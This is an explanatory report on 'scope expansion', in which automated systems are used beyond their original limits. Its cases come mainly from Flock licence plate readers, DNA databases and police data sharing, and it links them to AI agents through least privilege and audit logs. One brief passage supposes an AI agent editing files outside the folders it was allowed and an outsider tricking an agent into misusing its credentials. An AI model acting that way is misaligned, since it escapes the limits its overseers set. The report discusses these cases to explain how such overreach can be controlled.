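# How the authorized scope of autonomous systems widens after deployment: evidence from police technology and AI agents

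## What authorized scope is and how it widens

Police departments, city agencies and companies usually adopt automated systems under limits. For example, a city council may approve cameras for finding stolen cars, or a company may give a software assistant access to one code repository. The authorized scope of such a system is everything that a rule or setting permits at a given moment: the purposes it may serve, the people who may use it, the places and data it covers, and the actions it may take or trigger. These limits may be set in a written policy (a law, an ordinance, a department rule or a vendor's usage policy) or in the system's settings, and the two can conflict. Scope expansion is any later widening of the limits, or of what people actually do with the system, regardless of the limits.

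Surveillance scholars use the term "function creep" for the gradual use of a system beyond the purpose for which an organisation adopted it. Some of these expansions are abuses, while others happen because an organisation discovers useful new applications for its equipment. "Scope expansion" is the better term for comparing cases because, unlike "function creep", it doesn't imply wrongdoing.

### Four dimensions

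A hypothetical town installs cameras at six bus stops to fine drivers who park in the bus lane. Two clerks in the transport office can see the images, and one of them looks at every image before a fine goes out.

The system's purpose, or what it is for, changes when a detective looking for a burglar's van asks for last Tuesday's footage and the office hands it over. Access, or who may use the system, widens when the town gives the police their own login. Reach is the number of places, people or records the system covers, and it grows when the council puts cameras at sixty more stops or keeps images for a year instead of a week. Decision weight is how much follows from the output without a human check, and it rises when clerks who have fallen behind stop looking at the pictures and let the software send the fines.

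Reach, purpose and decision weight can change separately. Adding sixty cameras under the same rules changes only reach. Giving the police a login will probably add new purposes, because they look for more than parked cars. Decision weight is the hardest to follow from outside, because it can change without the town buying anything, holding a vote, or moving its cameras or clerks. The policy on the website may still promise that a person reviews each fine, which is true in a sense even if a clerk approves four hundred pictures an hour.

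In *An Ethics For The New Surveillance*, the sociologist Gary Marx (1998) proposed 29 questions for judging a surveillance practice, before most of these systems existed. They include whether the information serves the reasons given for collecting it, whether it stays with the original collector or migrates elsewhere, and whether a human reviews what the machine produces. Marx also observed that collectors tend to gather more than the task requires because they might later find a use for the surplus. To illustrate the temptation, he described rotating traffic cameras in Washington that could turn towards high-rise apartment buildings when traffic was slack near bedtime.

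### Formal and informal expansion

An expansion is formal when someone with the authority to widen the scope does so through a new law, policy, contract or default setting. It is informal when practice widens without such a decision, or against a rule. In the invented town, a council vote to open the footage to detectives would be formal, while the detective's phone call is informal. A formal expansion is not necessarily a good decision. A vendor that switches on a new feature for all its customers has made a formal expansion if the contract allows it, even though no customer considered the change.

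Sometimes people dispute the authority itself. In 2016 San Diego put thousands of cameras, microphones and other devices on its streetlights, and the city council approved them as environmental "sensors" for studying traffic and the atmosphere. Lilly Irani, a scholar of technology at the University of California, San Diego, complained in a commentary for Voice of San Diego that the police began taking video from the devices soon after installation and wrote their own policies for its use. Whether that counts as a formal widening of scope depends on whether a police department may set the terms of its own access to equipment that a council approved for another purpose.

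Neither term covers a system that oversteps limits nobody has changed. If an AI agent is told to repair one program and edits files in a folder that its instructions put off limits, its authorized scope stays the same. This is a failure of control, and the remedy is to enforce the limit. The same is true when an outsider tricks an agent into misusing its valid credentials, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. The distinction becomes less clear once people notice the overstepping, find it convenient and let it continue. They are then using the system that way, and the expansion is informal.

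Cases can be compared on five points: what the rules authorized at adoption, what people later did with the system, who decided, which rule applied, and what, if anything, stopped or reversed the change.

*Reassembling surveillance creep*, by Bøge and Lauritsen, traces how use of the Danish police DNA database widened. The Danish parliament set up the database in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes, among them homicide, sexual assault, battery and arson, and the police could register only people charged with those crimes. That autumn, there was a run of burglaries on the island of Bornholm. A new laboratory technique could draw a profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt or a soft-drink bottle, and burglars often left both behind. The police could not register burglars, but the law did not bar them from storing unidentified traces from any crime scene. So they stored the traces, took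 blood from people charged with burglary, and compared the two without registering the person. Early in 2001, one burglar's sample matched four stored traces, and the investigation ended in 44 counts of burglary and theft.

One local police force made this decision, and the others copied it. In Copenhagen, officers collected butts and bottles during raids on hash markets to link dealers to the stands they had abandoned. By 2004, unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered all other profiles in the database combined. The police had kept to the letter of the 2000 law that applied. After about five years of informal expansion, parliament formalized the change in 2005 by widening the law to let the police register burglars, dealers and most other people charged with crimes that carry prison sentences.

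One further expansion did stall. In 2005 seven European countries agreed in Prüm, Germany, to let their police forces search one another's DNA databases. The network later became an EU project and was due in August 2011. Five years later it was only partly working, and Denmark was not fully connected. Some governments had struggled to find parliamentary majorities, the national DNA profiles were incompatible, and much of the software was home-made. Hardly any of the delay came from oversight, and the incompatible software that held up the expansion for years was not intended as a safeguard.

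### Function creep and the problem of learning

The word "creep" probably came to this subject from the military. *Mission Creep in Newborn Screening and DNA Forensics*, an article in the Texas Law Review, traces "mission creep" to about 1993 and the humanitarian operations in Somalia, where troops who thought they had finished after thirty days were doing something else after sixty. Nelkin and Andrews (1999) applied a version of the term to genetic identification in *DNA identification and surveillance creep*. In *It all happened so slowly*, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) examined Norway's DNA database, which had grown considerably in September 2008. They described function creep as changes in the use of a technology, especially additions to it, and asked which safeguards could make it governable. Bøge and Lauritsen report that Dahl and Sætnan attribute function creep to the creativity of users,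 the technology's openness to more than one interpretation, and shifts in what people find acceptable once the equipment is in place.

The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase "function creep" and that none had analysed it. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". "Proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do, so the definition needs a baseline. "Transformative" means that the change must be one of kind, so adding more murderers to a database of murderers doesn't count. "Imperceptibly" explains why nobody objected at the time, since each step looked like a little more of the same. "Contestable" leaves open whether the change is acceptable. On this account, calling something function creep means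 saying that a change of kind has taken place and that a debate about it is overdue.

Koops therefore proposes, in the researcher Arif Kornweitz's summary, that those responsible for a system should regularly assess how it functions. If its function has crept, they should argue why the change fits what the system is supposed to do, or take measures to make the change more acceptable. European data protection law has a stricter rule, the principle of purpose limitation. Organisations may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. But broad national security mandates can override the principle, and what counts as incompatible is often unclear.

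In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that treating a new use as an exception is the wrong starting point, because face recognition and similar technologies are built to be repurposed. New uses should be expected, and calling them exceptions suggests a control over the system that nobody has. Kornweitz would instead ask who got to define the proper purpose. This is a fair criticism of any definition that needs a baseline. It is less damaging where a legislature or council wrote the baseline down, because later uses can then be compared with that text, even by someone who objects to the people who wrote it.

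Kornweitz also gives a good example of repurposing that nearly everyone would welcome. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues took a system that scored patients' health risks and tested whether it treated Black and white patients alike, a use its makers had not built in. They found that it rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients, because it used past spending as a stand-in for medical need and less money was spent on Black patients.

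An organisation often cannot know what a tool is good for until it has used it for a while, and a rule that limited every system to its first stated purpose would waste that knowledge. Harm is a poor test for telling creep from legitimate learning. The Bornholm police solved dozens of burglaries, but they also changed whom the database was for. Bøge and Lauritsen do not treat creep as inherently bad or automatic. They argue that people have to arrange the laws, equipment and support from colleagues that a new use needs, and that the attempt can fail.

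A more workable test is whether someone entitled to refuse the new use got to decide on it while refusing was still easy. The Danish parliament did get to decide, but by 2005 most police districts had worked the new way for years, and a refusal would have meant dismantling a routine that solved crimes. The test is of little help with changes too small for anyone to bring to a vote, but people can usually apply it using the written record, without having to agree on whether the new use was a good idea.

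### In what sense these systems are autonomous

The police technologies in the following cases are autonomous in a limited sense. They detect, match or fly without a person directing every step, but people act on the results and make any arrests. An automated license plate reader (ALPR) uses cameras to record passing vehicles and makes their plates, times and places searchable. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts police to matches as they pass. A police drone can fly itself to an address while an operator watches the video. Decision weight matters so much in these cases because the only step between an alert and a stop in the street is whatever checking officers do.

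An AI agent is an AI model equipped with tools that let it act directly, for example by running code or sending messages. *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), gives the web browser as a typical tool. If there is a human check, it may be a permission prompt that asks a person to approve a single action before the agent takes it.

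Two older ideas from computer security, least privilege and the audit log, apply to both AI agents and police databases. NIST's *least privilege* entry, in the glossary of the US standards institute, defines it as restricting users, and the processes that act for them, to the minimum access their assigned tasks need. NIST's *audit log* entry describes a chronological record of system activities, which for a police database means who searched, when, and for what stated reason. Least privilege is meant to prevent use outside the authorized scope. An audit log can reveal such use afterwards, but only if someone reads it. The companion report on agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes least privilege the first of its ten principles and auditability the third.

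Designers partly determine how narrow a grant can be. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would let agents hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In settings such as healthcare, an agent would get access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends. The proposal would also limit the operations an agent may perform, for example by letting it read certain rows of a table but change nothing. In the terms used above, this last limit narrows reach and decision weight at the same time.

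### Policing as evidence

The authorized scope of police technology has been widening for longer than that of AI agents, and the process is better documented. Police departments often have to work under written rules, which can be compared with what they do in practice. Plate reader systems keep logs of searches, and public records laws let reporters and residents request documents. People who object can go to court, where a department has to explain its actions. Few private companies leave comparable records when they loosen software settings.

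The same features bias the sample. *Surveying Surveillance*, by Oliver and Kugler, found that research on American police technology over-represents large departments, such as those in Los Angeles, Baltimore, Seattle, Oakland and San Diego, although more than two-thirds of local departments serve fewer than 10,000 people. The paper's own survey, conducted in June and July 2020, found plate readers in 36% of departments in jurisdictions of more than 10,000 residents and in 7% of those in the smallest jurisdictions. For drones, the figures were 45% and 4%. Adoption may have changed in the six years since. The figures are also uncertain because only about 6% of the 7,339 invited departments responded, and they may well differ from those that did not.

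Only a small share of the responding departments had formal policies for their surveillance tools. Without a written limit, outsiders have very little basis for judging whether a tool's authorized scope has widened. The well-documented cases therefore come disproportionately from places that had rules, and probably also from places with active local newspapers and litigants.

Police secrecy also affects which cases become known. Oliver and Kugler describe the police as notoriously secretive about surveillance, and the case studies they reviewed suggest that large departments acquire and use these tools in relative secrecy until outside pressure forces disclosure. A department that bought plate readers to find stolen cars and used them only for that makes no news. Neither does one that went far beyond its policy and was never found out. Omitting the first kind of department makes expansion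 look more common than it is, while omitting the second makes it look less common. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a count of known cases gives no estimate of how often scope expands. Known cases also make detection look more reliable than it is, because an informal expansion generally becomes known only when an audit, a lawsuit or a reporter reveals it. The cases are much better evidence of how an expansion happened: what the rule permitted, who went past it or rewrote it, and in what order.

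## License plate readers: how the permitted purposes widened

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, supplies automated license plate readers to thousands of American police agencies. The company counts more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, according to the news service Stateline (Watford, 2026). Flock and the police generally presented these cameras as a way to catch car thieves, find missing people and solve violent crimes. Officers have since also used them to check where schoolchildren live, vet job applicants and look into complaints about loud music.

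### From a passing car to a line in a log

A roadside camera photographs the back of each passing vehicle. Software then turns the plate into text and checks it against databases such as the FBI's list of stolen vehicles, according to the security association ASIS International. If the plate matches an entry, officers in the area get an alert.

Most cars match nothing, but the system still stores each one's plate, make, model, colour and distinguishing features, along with the time and place. Until August 2026, Flock kept these records for 30 days by default. Police can search them later, and the purposes widened mainly through these searches.

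An officer can search by plate number or by description alone. In June 2025, police in Tempe, Arizona, apparently searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period. A search covers the agency's own cameras and those of every agency that shares data with it. Each agency decides whom to share with, but most share broadly, often nationwide, so a single search commonly covers the networks of thousands of agencies.

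Police generally needed no warrant to run a search, but the officer running it first had to fill in a "reason" field. Until 2026 this was a free-text box, and one word was enough. The system added the search and the reason to the audit log. Flock Safety told California agencies in February 2026 that they could see every instance of sharing in these logs.

Agencies didn't necessarily read the logs. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse*, kept by a public interest law firm that is suing several cities over their cameras, describes evidence from the firm's case against Norfolk, Virginia. The reason entered for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years was "cj", "stolen" or "inv". One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

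### What the public heard and what officers typed

Flock Safety promised in its *Privacy and Ethics Factsheet*, included in one city council's meeting papers, that the system would delete footage after 30 days unless elected officials set a different period. In a Q&A on the website of Westfield, Indiana, the company said it did not work with federal agencies on immigration enforcement. After the first cameras went up in Ridgeland, Mississippi, the police chief told the press that they helped with cases ranging from "theft to crimes of violence".

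The retention period was a real limit, because the software enforced it. The chief's remark that cameras help to solve thefts described one use without forbidding others, although residents could easily have taken it as a limit. In many towns, then, the settings allowed a much wider range of purposes than people had heard about.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches that more than 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. It then looked for words such as "protest" in the field where officers enter the reason for a search. EFF campaigns against these camera networks, but its count is based on what officers themselves wrote.

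The method can undercount or overcount a particular use. Police gave only a vague reason, such as "investigation" or "suspect", for about 20 percent of the searches, so any count of a particular use is probably too low. More specific wording can also mislead. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged one search as "Employment Background", but the chief told EFF that this was a poor choice of words and that the officer was investigating a possible protective order violation found during a background check.

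### Schools, job applicants and loud music

A later EFF analysis of everyday uses included Buford City Schools, a Georgia district with about 6,000 students and its own police. Some families give a false address to get a child into a sought-after district, and Buford's officers used Flock to check whether families lived in the small city it serves. Between January 2025 and March 2026, they ran more than 375 searches with school residency verification, or "RV", as the reason. These made up more than half of their plate searches in that period, and three-quarters in the first three months of 2026. Some of the searches covered more than 5,800 networks around the country.

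A district spokesperson defended the practice, telling the local publisher Appen Media that Buford has continuing problems with residency fraud and that Flock is one of the tools it uses to verify where families live. The district therefore endorses the practice, but defending it after hundreds of searches is different from deciding on it beforehand.

Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, ran 35 searches about students at five schools in three months of 2025. The department told EFF that officers had not checked families as they enrolled but had investigated forms they believed to be false. It added that parents had been warned that a false statement could be a felony. The distinction between checking every family and investigating suspect forms is reasonable, but the log did not record it. After EFF's inquiry, the department said it would change how it documents such searches, but it defended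 having run them.

Police logged far fewer searches as checks on job applicants. Police in Little Elm, Texas, ran ten searches across 6,306 networks with "EMPLOYMENT" as the reason, and the sheriff's office in Jefferson County, Missouri, ran six. Texas City police logged three as "pre employment background". Applying for a job gives police no reason to suspect a crime, so if the labels are accurate, these searches are further from the original purpose than the residency checks, which at least involved possible fraud.

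EFF also found 26 agencies that had searched license plate data over noise complaints, about house parties, loud exhausts or "music". Some of these searches covered more than 6,500 networks. Ridgeland's police appear in all three groups, though their "residency" searches may have concerned something other than schools. The city now has more than 50 cameras, about one for every 500 residents, and can search tens of thousands more. The department did not respond to EFF's questions.

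Each of these searches could seem like a small step to the officer who ran it. A false residency form may be a crime, and noise complaints are ordinary police work. The camera was already installed, and another search took a few seconds. Apart from the reason field, little showed when police began using a tool for serious crime to answer any question about a car.

### Protests and a disputed abortion case

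Protest searches are more serious because they involve constitutional rights. More than 50 federal, state and local agencies ran hundreds of searches in connection with protests during the ten months that EFF studied. Tulsa's police logged at least 38, including some that coincided with a rally against deportation raids and a "No Kings" march against the Trump administration. The reason logged was often just "protest". Three agencies also searched for activists from Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group known for civil disobedience at factory farms.

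Some of the searches probably protected the demonstrators. An Arizona officer was looking into a "no kings rock threat", and an officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that someone meant to cause harm during protests. EFF acknowledges this, and also that other searches may have concerned actual crimes. But in most cases officers did not name an offense. Some agencies had a written policy against using plate readers to monitor activity protected by the First Amendment, but the software still accepted "protest" as a reason.

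A search in Johnson County, Texas, shows that even a detailed reason may not make the purpose of a search clear. In May 2025 an officer there searched more than 83,000 cameras, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said that the woman was a missing person who might be in danger, and that nobody was investigating her for a crime. EFF later obtained documents showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus", logged evidence of a self-managed abortion and consulted prosecutors about possible charges. The documents are hard to reconcile with the claim that this was only a welfare check, though deputies may also have been worried about the woman.

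### The phone in the left hand

In November 2025 Flock published a post stating that its plate reader system "is not used to enforce traffic violations". The following month the Georgia State Patrol ticketed a motorcyclist for holding a phone and wrote on the ticket that a Flock camera had captured the violation. 404 Media reported the case, and EFF compared the ticket with Flock's statement.

Flock had described a limit that its product did not impose. A photograph sharp enough to identify a motorcycle can also show what the rider is holding, and nothing stopped a trooper from using it to write a ticket. One ticket does not amount to a program of traffic enforcement, and the trooper may never have seen Flock's post. But Flock has since listed six traffic enforcement companies on its partner page. If police enforce traffic law through those partnerships, they will be formally using Flock's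 readers for something the company said they did not do.

### Flock's defence

Flock Safety's *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026) argues that the abuses are real but rare. The company points out that its cameras take single images on public roads, and that more than 30 courts have declined to treat this as tracking a person's movements as a whole. It also says that 19 of about 3,900 agencies, or 0.48 percent, ran searches related to protests. That count covers only the No Kings rallies. EFF found more than 50 agencies across all protests, which is still a small minority. EFF's count is a minimum, because a search labelled "investigation" could also have been about a protest.

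Flock made a similar argument when EFF identified more than 80 agencies whose officers had used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Flock called the language wrong and blamed training and supervision rather than the technology. That is a fair response to the slurs but less convincing as a general defence, because the free-text box where officers typed them also allowed searches that named no crime.

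The argument for the cameras is that they help solve crimes. Flock's chief executive wrote in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) that Flock assists in more than a million solved crimes a year, and that in July 2026 alone it detected over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars. These are the vendor's figures, and "assists" is a broad term, so the total includes some crimes that would have been solved anyway. Still, even if the counts of missing people and stolen cars were considerably exaggerated, the benefit would not be trivial.

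Police have also used the system in prominent cases. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026), an Associated Press report, mentions the search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University and the arrest of a former police officer from North Carolina who, according to the authorities, had threatened to attack a festival in Louisiana. A grand jury declined to charge the former officer.

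A department could stop using plate readers for residency checks and music complaints and still find as many stolen cars, so none of this does much to justify those uses. It is harder to say whether a rule can exclude them without slowing urgent searches. Flock later decided to require case codes, with an exception for emergencies, which suggests that the company thinks a rule can.

### Officers who searched for people they knew

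Departments do not defend officers who use license plate readers to track former partners. According to Rankin and Lauer, The Washington Post reported in August 2026 that it had found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of unauthorized use of Flock. Many had allegedly tracked relatives or current or former partners.

The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) is longer, with 197 incidents in early September 2026. The two totals are not comparable because the institute also counts misread plates, wrongful stops and plate readers from other companies, and it often enters each officer in a department separately. Its list is most useful for details of individual cases, many of which are still allegations.

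In Savannah, Georgia, the police department fired four officers and two civilian employees in August 2026 over searches that involved friends and relatives. Its investigation also found that an officer had given an outside agency access to the city's system. Flock's audit tool, which the department had adopted voluntarily, flagged the activity. The department referred all six people to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, and the Institute for Justice lists charges against three of the officers and one of the civilians. In Bibb County, Georgia, three former deputies face charges of stalking and other crimes. Each allegedly used Flock to track someone they were in a relationship with.

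A Kentucky officer is accused of tracking an ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times (Scripps News, *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex*, 2026). In Haines City, Florida, an officer allegedly searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026. The system logged the searches as they happened, so the department had the evidence in its own records for nearly two years, but apparently nobody who looked at them saw anything wrong.

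Internal audits exposed some of the officers on the institute's list, but outsiders exposed others. Departments in Sarasota, Florida, and Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, acted after a reporter asked questions. An investigation in Berkeley, Illinois, began because someone found their own plate on HaveIBeenFlocked, a website where people can check whether police have searched for them.

Georgia appears often in these cases, but its officers may not be worse than others. Georgia prosecutors can charge misuse of a license plate reader system as an offense in itself, and WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, has been counting cases. The station's *2 former officers arrested, accused of misusing Flock cameras* (2026) reports that, by its count, authorities had arrested or investigated at least 40 Georgia officers by mid-November. Other states may have just as many such searches but fewer people looking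 for them.

The criminologist Ian Adams told the Associated Press that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen these "curiosity searches", because officers had misused older police databases in the same way. If so, Flock and its customers had good reason to build in checks from the start.

### The controls of August 2026

On August 13, 2026, when dozens of towns were already giving up their cameras, Langley announced new controls, several of which made an existing option mandatory. The table shows their status as of late 2026, based on Langley's announcement and TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (September 24, 2026).

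| Control | What it does | State of the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Case codes | An officer must link each search to a case. In an emergency the officer can skip this, and the system flags the search for review. | Optional since July 2025; compulsory by the end of 2026 |
| Audit Assistance | Software looks for unusual search activity and flags it to the agency's administrator. A planned lockout would suspend the user until someone reviews the activity. | More than a third of customers had it in August; compulsory by the end of 2026; Flock was still developing the lockout in September |
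| Seven-day retention | The default falls from 30 days to seven. In "Evidence Mode", detectives can keep specific records longer for an active case. | The default for new customers; existing customers must opt in |
| Filter by offense | An agency can let others search its cameras for some crimes and not for others. | Each agency decides whether to use it |

By September, Flock had also replaced the free-text box with a drop-down list of reasons based on the FBI's crime categories. Case codes and the audit tool were not yet required everywhere in mid-November, when Flock's website still listed both as due to become mandatory by the end of the year.

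Requiring a case code should be most effective against personal searches, because an officer would have to invent a case or use the number of a real one. It would be much less effective against searches about school residency or noise, since a department can open a case on either. The offense filter could let other agencies block such searches of their cameras, provided that the officer selects the true category. Seven-day retention would make it harder to work out where a family sleeps over several weeks, but the default does not apply to existing customers, who own the cameras already in place.

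The drop-down list may also hide searches that the free-text box revealed. EFF found Buford's searches because officers there typed "RV". If they had to choose from a list of crimes, they might well file the same search under fraud, and it would look like ordinary police work to anyone reading the log.

Critics doubted that the controls would work. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* disputes Flock's claim that recent arrests prove the value of its audit tool. Without knowing how many officers misuse the system, no one can tell whether the tool catches 95 percent of them or 5 percent, and no independent evaluator has tested it. The Savannah case is good evidence that the tool can catch officers who misuse the system, but it doesn't show how many the tool misses.

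The ACLU also recalled that Flock had introduced an earlier filter in June 2025 to block forbidden searches, such as abortion-related searches of data from Illinois, and that officers got past it by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe". The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* raised the same problem with the new filter, noting that it was unclear what would stop an officer from lying about the reason for a search. The ACLU called the shorter retention period a possible step in the right direction, but it would prefer 48 hours and worried that Evidence Mode might preserve data about people whom nobody suspects.

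Other critics cared less about the details than about who was in charge. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" because police officers would still decide when to search. He thinks judges should decide, by issuing warrants. EFF wants warrants too, and pointed out that nothing prevents Flock from reversing the controls if its police customers start moving to a competitor. The Republican senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation of the company in August, wrote in a letter published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that, in practice, Flock's internal policies are the only safeguards most Americans have. This seems right about much of the country, and it means that the limits on a public police power depend on one company's product decisions. Langley used to doubt that such decisions were his to make, but he has since told the BBC that the civil liberties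 groups are right that case numbers should be compulsory.

Others saw some value in the changes. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who studies police surveillance, called them "better than the opposite", but asked for judicial checks and more democratic debate. Chuck Wexler, who heads the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank, believes a community can balance privacy against effective policing, but expects this to depend more on department policy than on the company. Hawley also wants the police to have tools for catching offenders.

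It is too early to judge the results. On November 16, WSB-TV reported charges against two more former Georgia officers, but state investigators had opened those cases in August and September, before the main requirements were due. A trend may be hard to see even next year. Flock told Hawley that it keeps no single count of confirmed misuse, because its customers decide whether a search was justified.

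## License plate readers: how outside agencies gained access to city data

Buford's school police could search thousands of camera networks because other agencies had given them access. A city with strict rules for its own officers can therefore still lose control of its data if officers elsewhere can search it. San Francisco's police began using Flock cameras in 2024, under a state law meant to keep the data inside California. Agencies from outside the state have since gained access to the data twice, in different ways.

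### What California law forbids

The law, SB 34, has applied since 2016. Under section 1798.90.55 of the California Civil Code, a public agency may not sell or otherwise transfer plate reader data, except to another public agency and only where other law permits it. The definition of a public agency covers the state, its cities and counties, and their agencies, so it excludes police in Texas and the FBI. The ban applies whatever the purpose of the request, so a California agency may not give the data to Nevada police for a murder investigation or to federal agents for a deportation. A second law, SB 54, bars California police from using their resources for immigration enforcement.

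Police have not always accepted this reading. In 2023, civil liberties groups found that 71 California agencies had broken the law, according to The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025). The state attorney general then issued guidance on how to comply. The California State Sheriffs' Association (2024) and two other police associations asked him to reconsider because they did not think SB 34 ruled out sharing with other states for legitimate law enforcement. The definition seems to support the attorney general. San Francisco's police and Flock now treat such sharing as forbidden.

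### 1.6 million searches

Agencies in other states could search San Francisco's license plate data directly, at least from August 2024 to February 2025. EFF (2025) reported that the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, had found 1.6 million such searches. Brian Hofer, who runs the civil rights group Secure Justice and has said he will sue the city again, puts the number at more than 1.7 million, from 3,841 agencies.

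A nationwide search goes to thousands of networks at once, so most of the officers were probably not looking for anyone in San Francisco and may not have known that the search included its cameras. The total is therefore better evidence of how open the network was than of how many San Francisco drivers anyone tracked. At least 19 searches referred to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and some searches with vaguer entries may also have been related to ICE.

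It is still unclear who gave outside agencies access to the network. The ACLU of Northern California and EFF complained in a letter to the police chief, *San Francisco Police Department Failure to Comply with California Privacy Law* (2025), that the department had reportedly declared the access closed without explaining how outsiders got it. Flock Safety maintains that customers choose whom to share data with. It disabled National Lookup, its nationwide search feature, for all California agencies in March 2025. Plaintiffs in a class action filed in February 2026 blame Flock for the sharing.

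In *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026), Flock admitted that some California networks had been "inadvertently accessible" to agencies in other states, and that in some cases its earlier logging was too limited to establish the cause. The evidence needed to determine how those agencies gained access may therefore not exist. Flock has since begun logging every change to the sharing settings. Before that, a department could look up who had searched its cameras but could not always find out who had given them access.

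### Night searches through two partners

In May 2026, San Francisco police staff doing a routine audit found that one of the department's approved partners had run 299 searches over about a year on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies. National Lookup had been off for more than a year by the time of the audit, and none of those agencies had logged in.

That partner was the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), one of about 80 fusion centers around the country that pool information among local, state and federal agencies. Mission Local (2026) reported that NCRIC had in turn given access "during night hours" to analysts from the Western States Information Network (WSIN). WSIN is a federally funded group in Sacramento that supports police across the western states, and its analysts ran the searches.

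*San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that about three dozen agencies had requested license plate queries. They included the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service, the US Marshals, the Forest Service, and the state police of Idaho and Oregon. Many of the stated reasons were serious crimes, such as homicide, kidnapping and the sexual assault of a minor. Others were theft, prostitution and poaching.

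Each step could look permitted to the people responsible for it. The San Francisco police were sharing data with a California agency, which SB 34 allows. Their policy also let them share data with "law enforcement partners" as needed for an investigation, according to Gazetteer SF's *The SFPD technicality that may bring a Flock to your street*. NCRIC was letting another California-based intelligence group do the same kind of work at night. WSIN's analysts were answering requests from police agencies, which is what Congress funds the network to do. The officers who made the requests, in Boise or Portland for example, had no particular reason to know California law.

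Together, though, these steps let an Idaho trooper obtain a search that no San Francisco officer may run for him. The San Francisco Police Department's staff notice *26-011 ALPR Data Searches* forbids members, including those on joint task forces, to run queries at the request of federal or out-of-state agencies. It also describes the department's plate reader platforms as "disabled from sharing" with such agencies. Neither safeguard covers this route. The notice binds the department's own members, and none of them ran the searches. A block on outside agencies depends on who is logged in, which here was an approved California user, and the software could not identify who had asked the analyst for the search.

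A partner therefore widened the access, and did so informally, since nobody with the authority to waive the state's rule had waived it. WSIN says its analysts did not know the law, which is a poor excuse for an information-sharing body based in the state capital. San Francisco also deserves some of the blame for how it first granted access. A fusion center exists to pass information between levels of government, so a city that gives one access under a law forbidding federal sharing should set an explicit condition on what the center may do for other agencies. In Piedmont Exedra's account, the police said only that they authorized NCRIC "as allowed by state law", and it is unclear whether they set any such condition.

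### What the audit could not establish

The police chief, Derrick Lew, cut off NCRIC's access, notified its supervisors and had the department review all of NCRIC's searches. According to the minutes of the San Francisco Police Commission (2026), he reported the findings on June 17 and said access for both NCRIC and WSIN remained off. WSIN has changed its policies, and the city's Human Rights Commission and Department of Police Accountability are investigating. Lew kept the cameras, which he credits with helping to reduce crime. At the time, the department was sharing the cameras' data with 319 California agencies.

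The audit detected the misuse and led the chief to end it, but only after about a year. Flock's spokesman told KTVU, in *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*, "This is how accountability is designed to work." That is a fair description only of San Francisco's department. Each of the 299 searches also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies, which presumably had the same entries in their own logs, and Lew said that San Francisco was the only one to discover the problem.

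The department did not know what the outside agencies had learned from the analysts because it could not tell which queries had produced a hit, Lew said in remarks reported by KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'*. The audit went back only to May 1, 2025, so it does not cover any earlier searches by the same route.

Lew said that none of the queries mentioned immigration enforcement or reproductive rights, and that neither ICE nor the Department of Homeland Security was among the agencies identified. This offers some reassurance, but it relies on what analysts typed in their queries and doesn't cover what the recipients did with the data afterward. The IRS, for example, gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 people in 2025. There is no evidence that recipients passed any plate data to ICE.

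The true number of improper searches could be higher than 299. By the department's percentage, those 299 were about one in 20,000 of that year's searches, and the full set was far too large for anyone to read individually. The Redwood City Pulse obtained that city's log and found almost 800,000 searches from NCRIC alone in two weeks of January 2025. That is about 40 a minute, day and night, so most must have been automated. If an analyst ran a search for another agency without naming it, an auditor would probably have taken the search for NCRIC's own.

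The department also stated that no federal or out-of-state agency "ever had direct access" to its Flock system, a claim Hofer calls false. The statement is consistent with the 299 searches but hard to reconcile with the 1.6 million earlier ones.

### Mountain View's unapproved settings

Police in Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, worked with Flock to design a system that prohibited out-of-state sharing and required the chief or an appointee to approve every agency that received access. But Flock turned on a nationwide search setting without the department's permission or knowledge, according to the *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026).

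From August to November 2024, the setting affected only the city's first camera. The federal agencies that accessed its data included two offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, two air force bases, and the Lake Mead National Recreation Area in Nevada. Flock had kept no records for those months, so it could not determine whether any searches had returned plate information.

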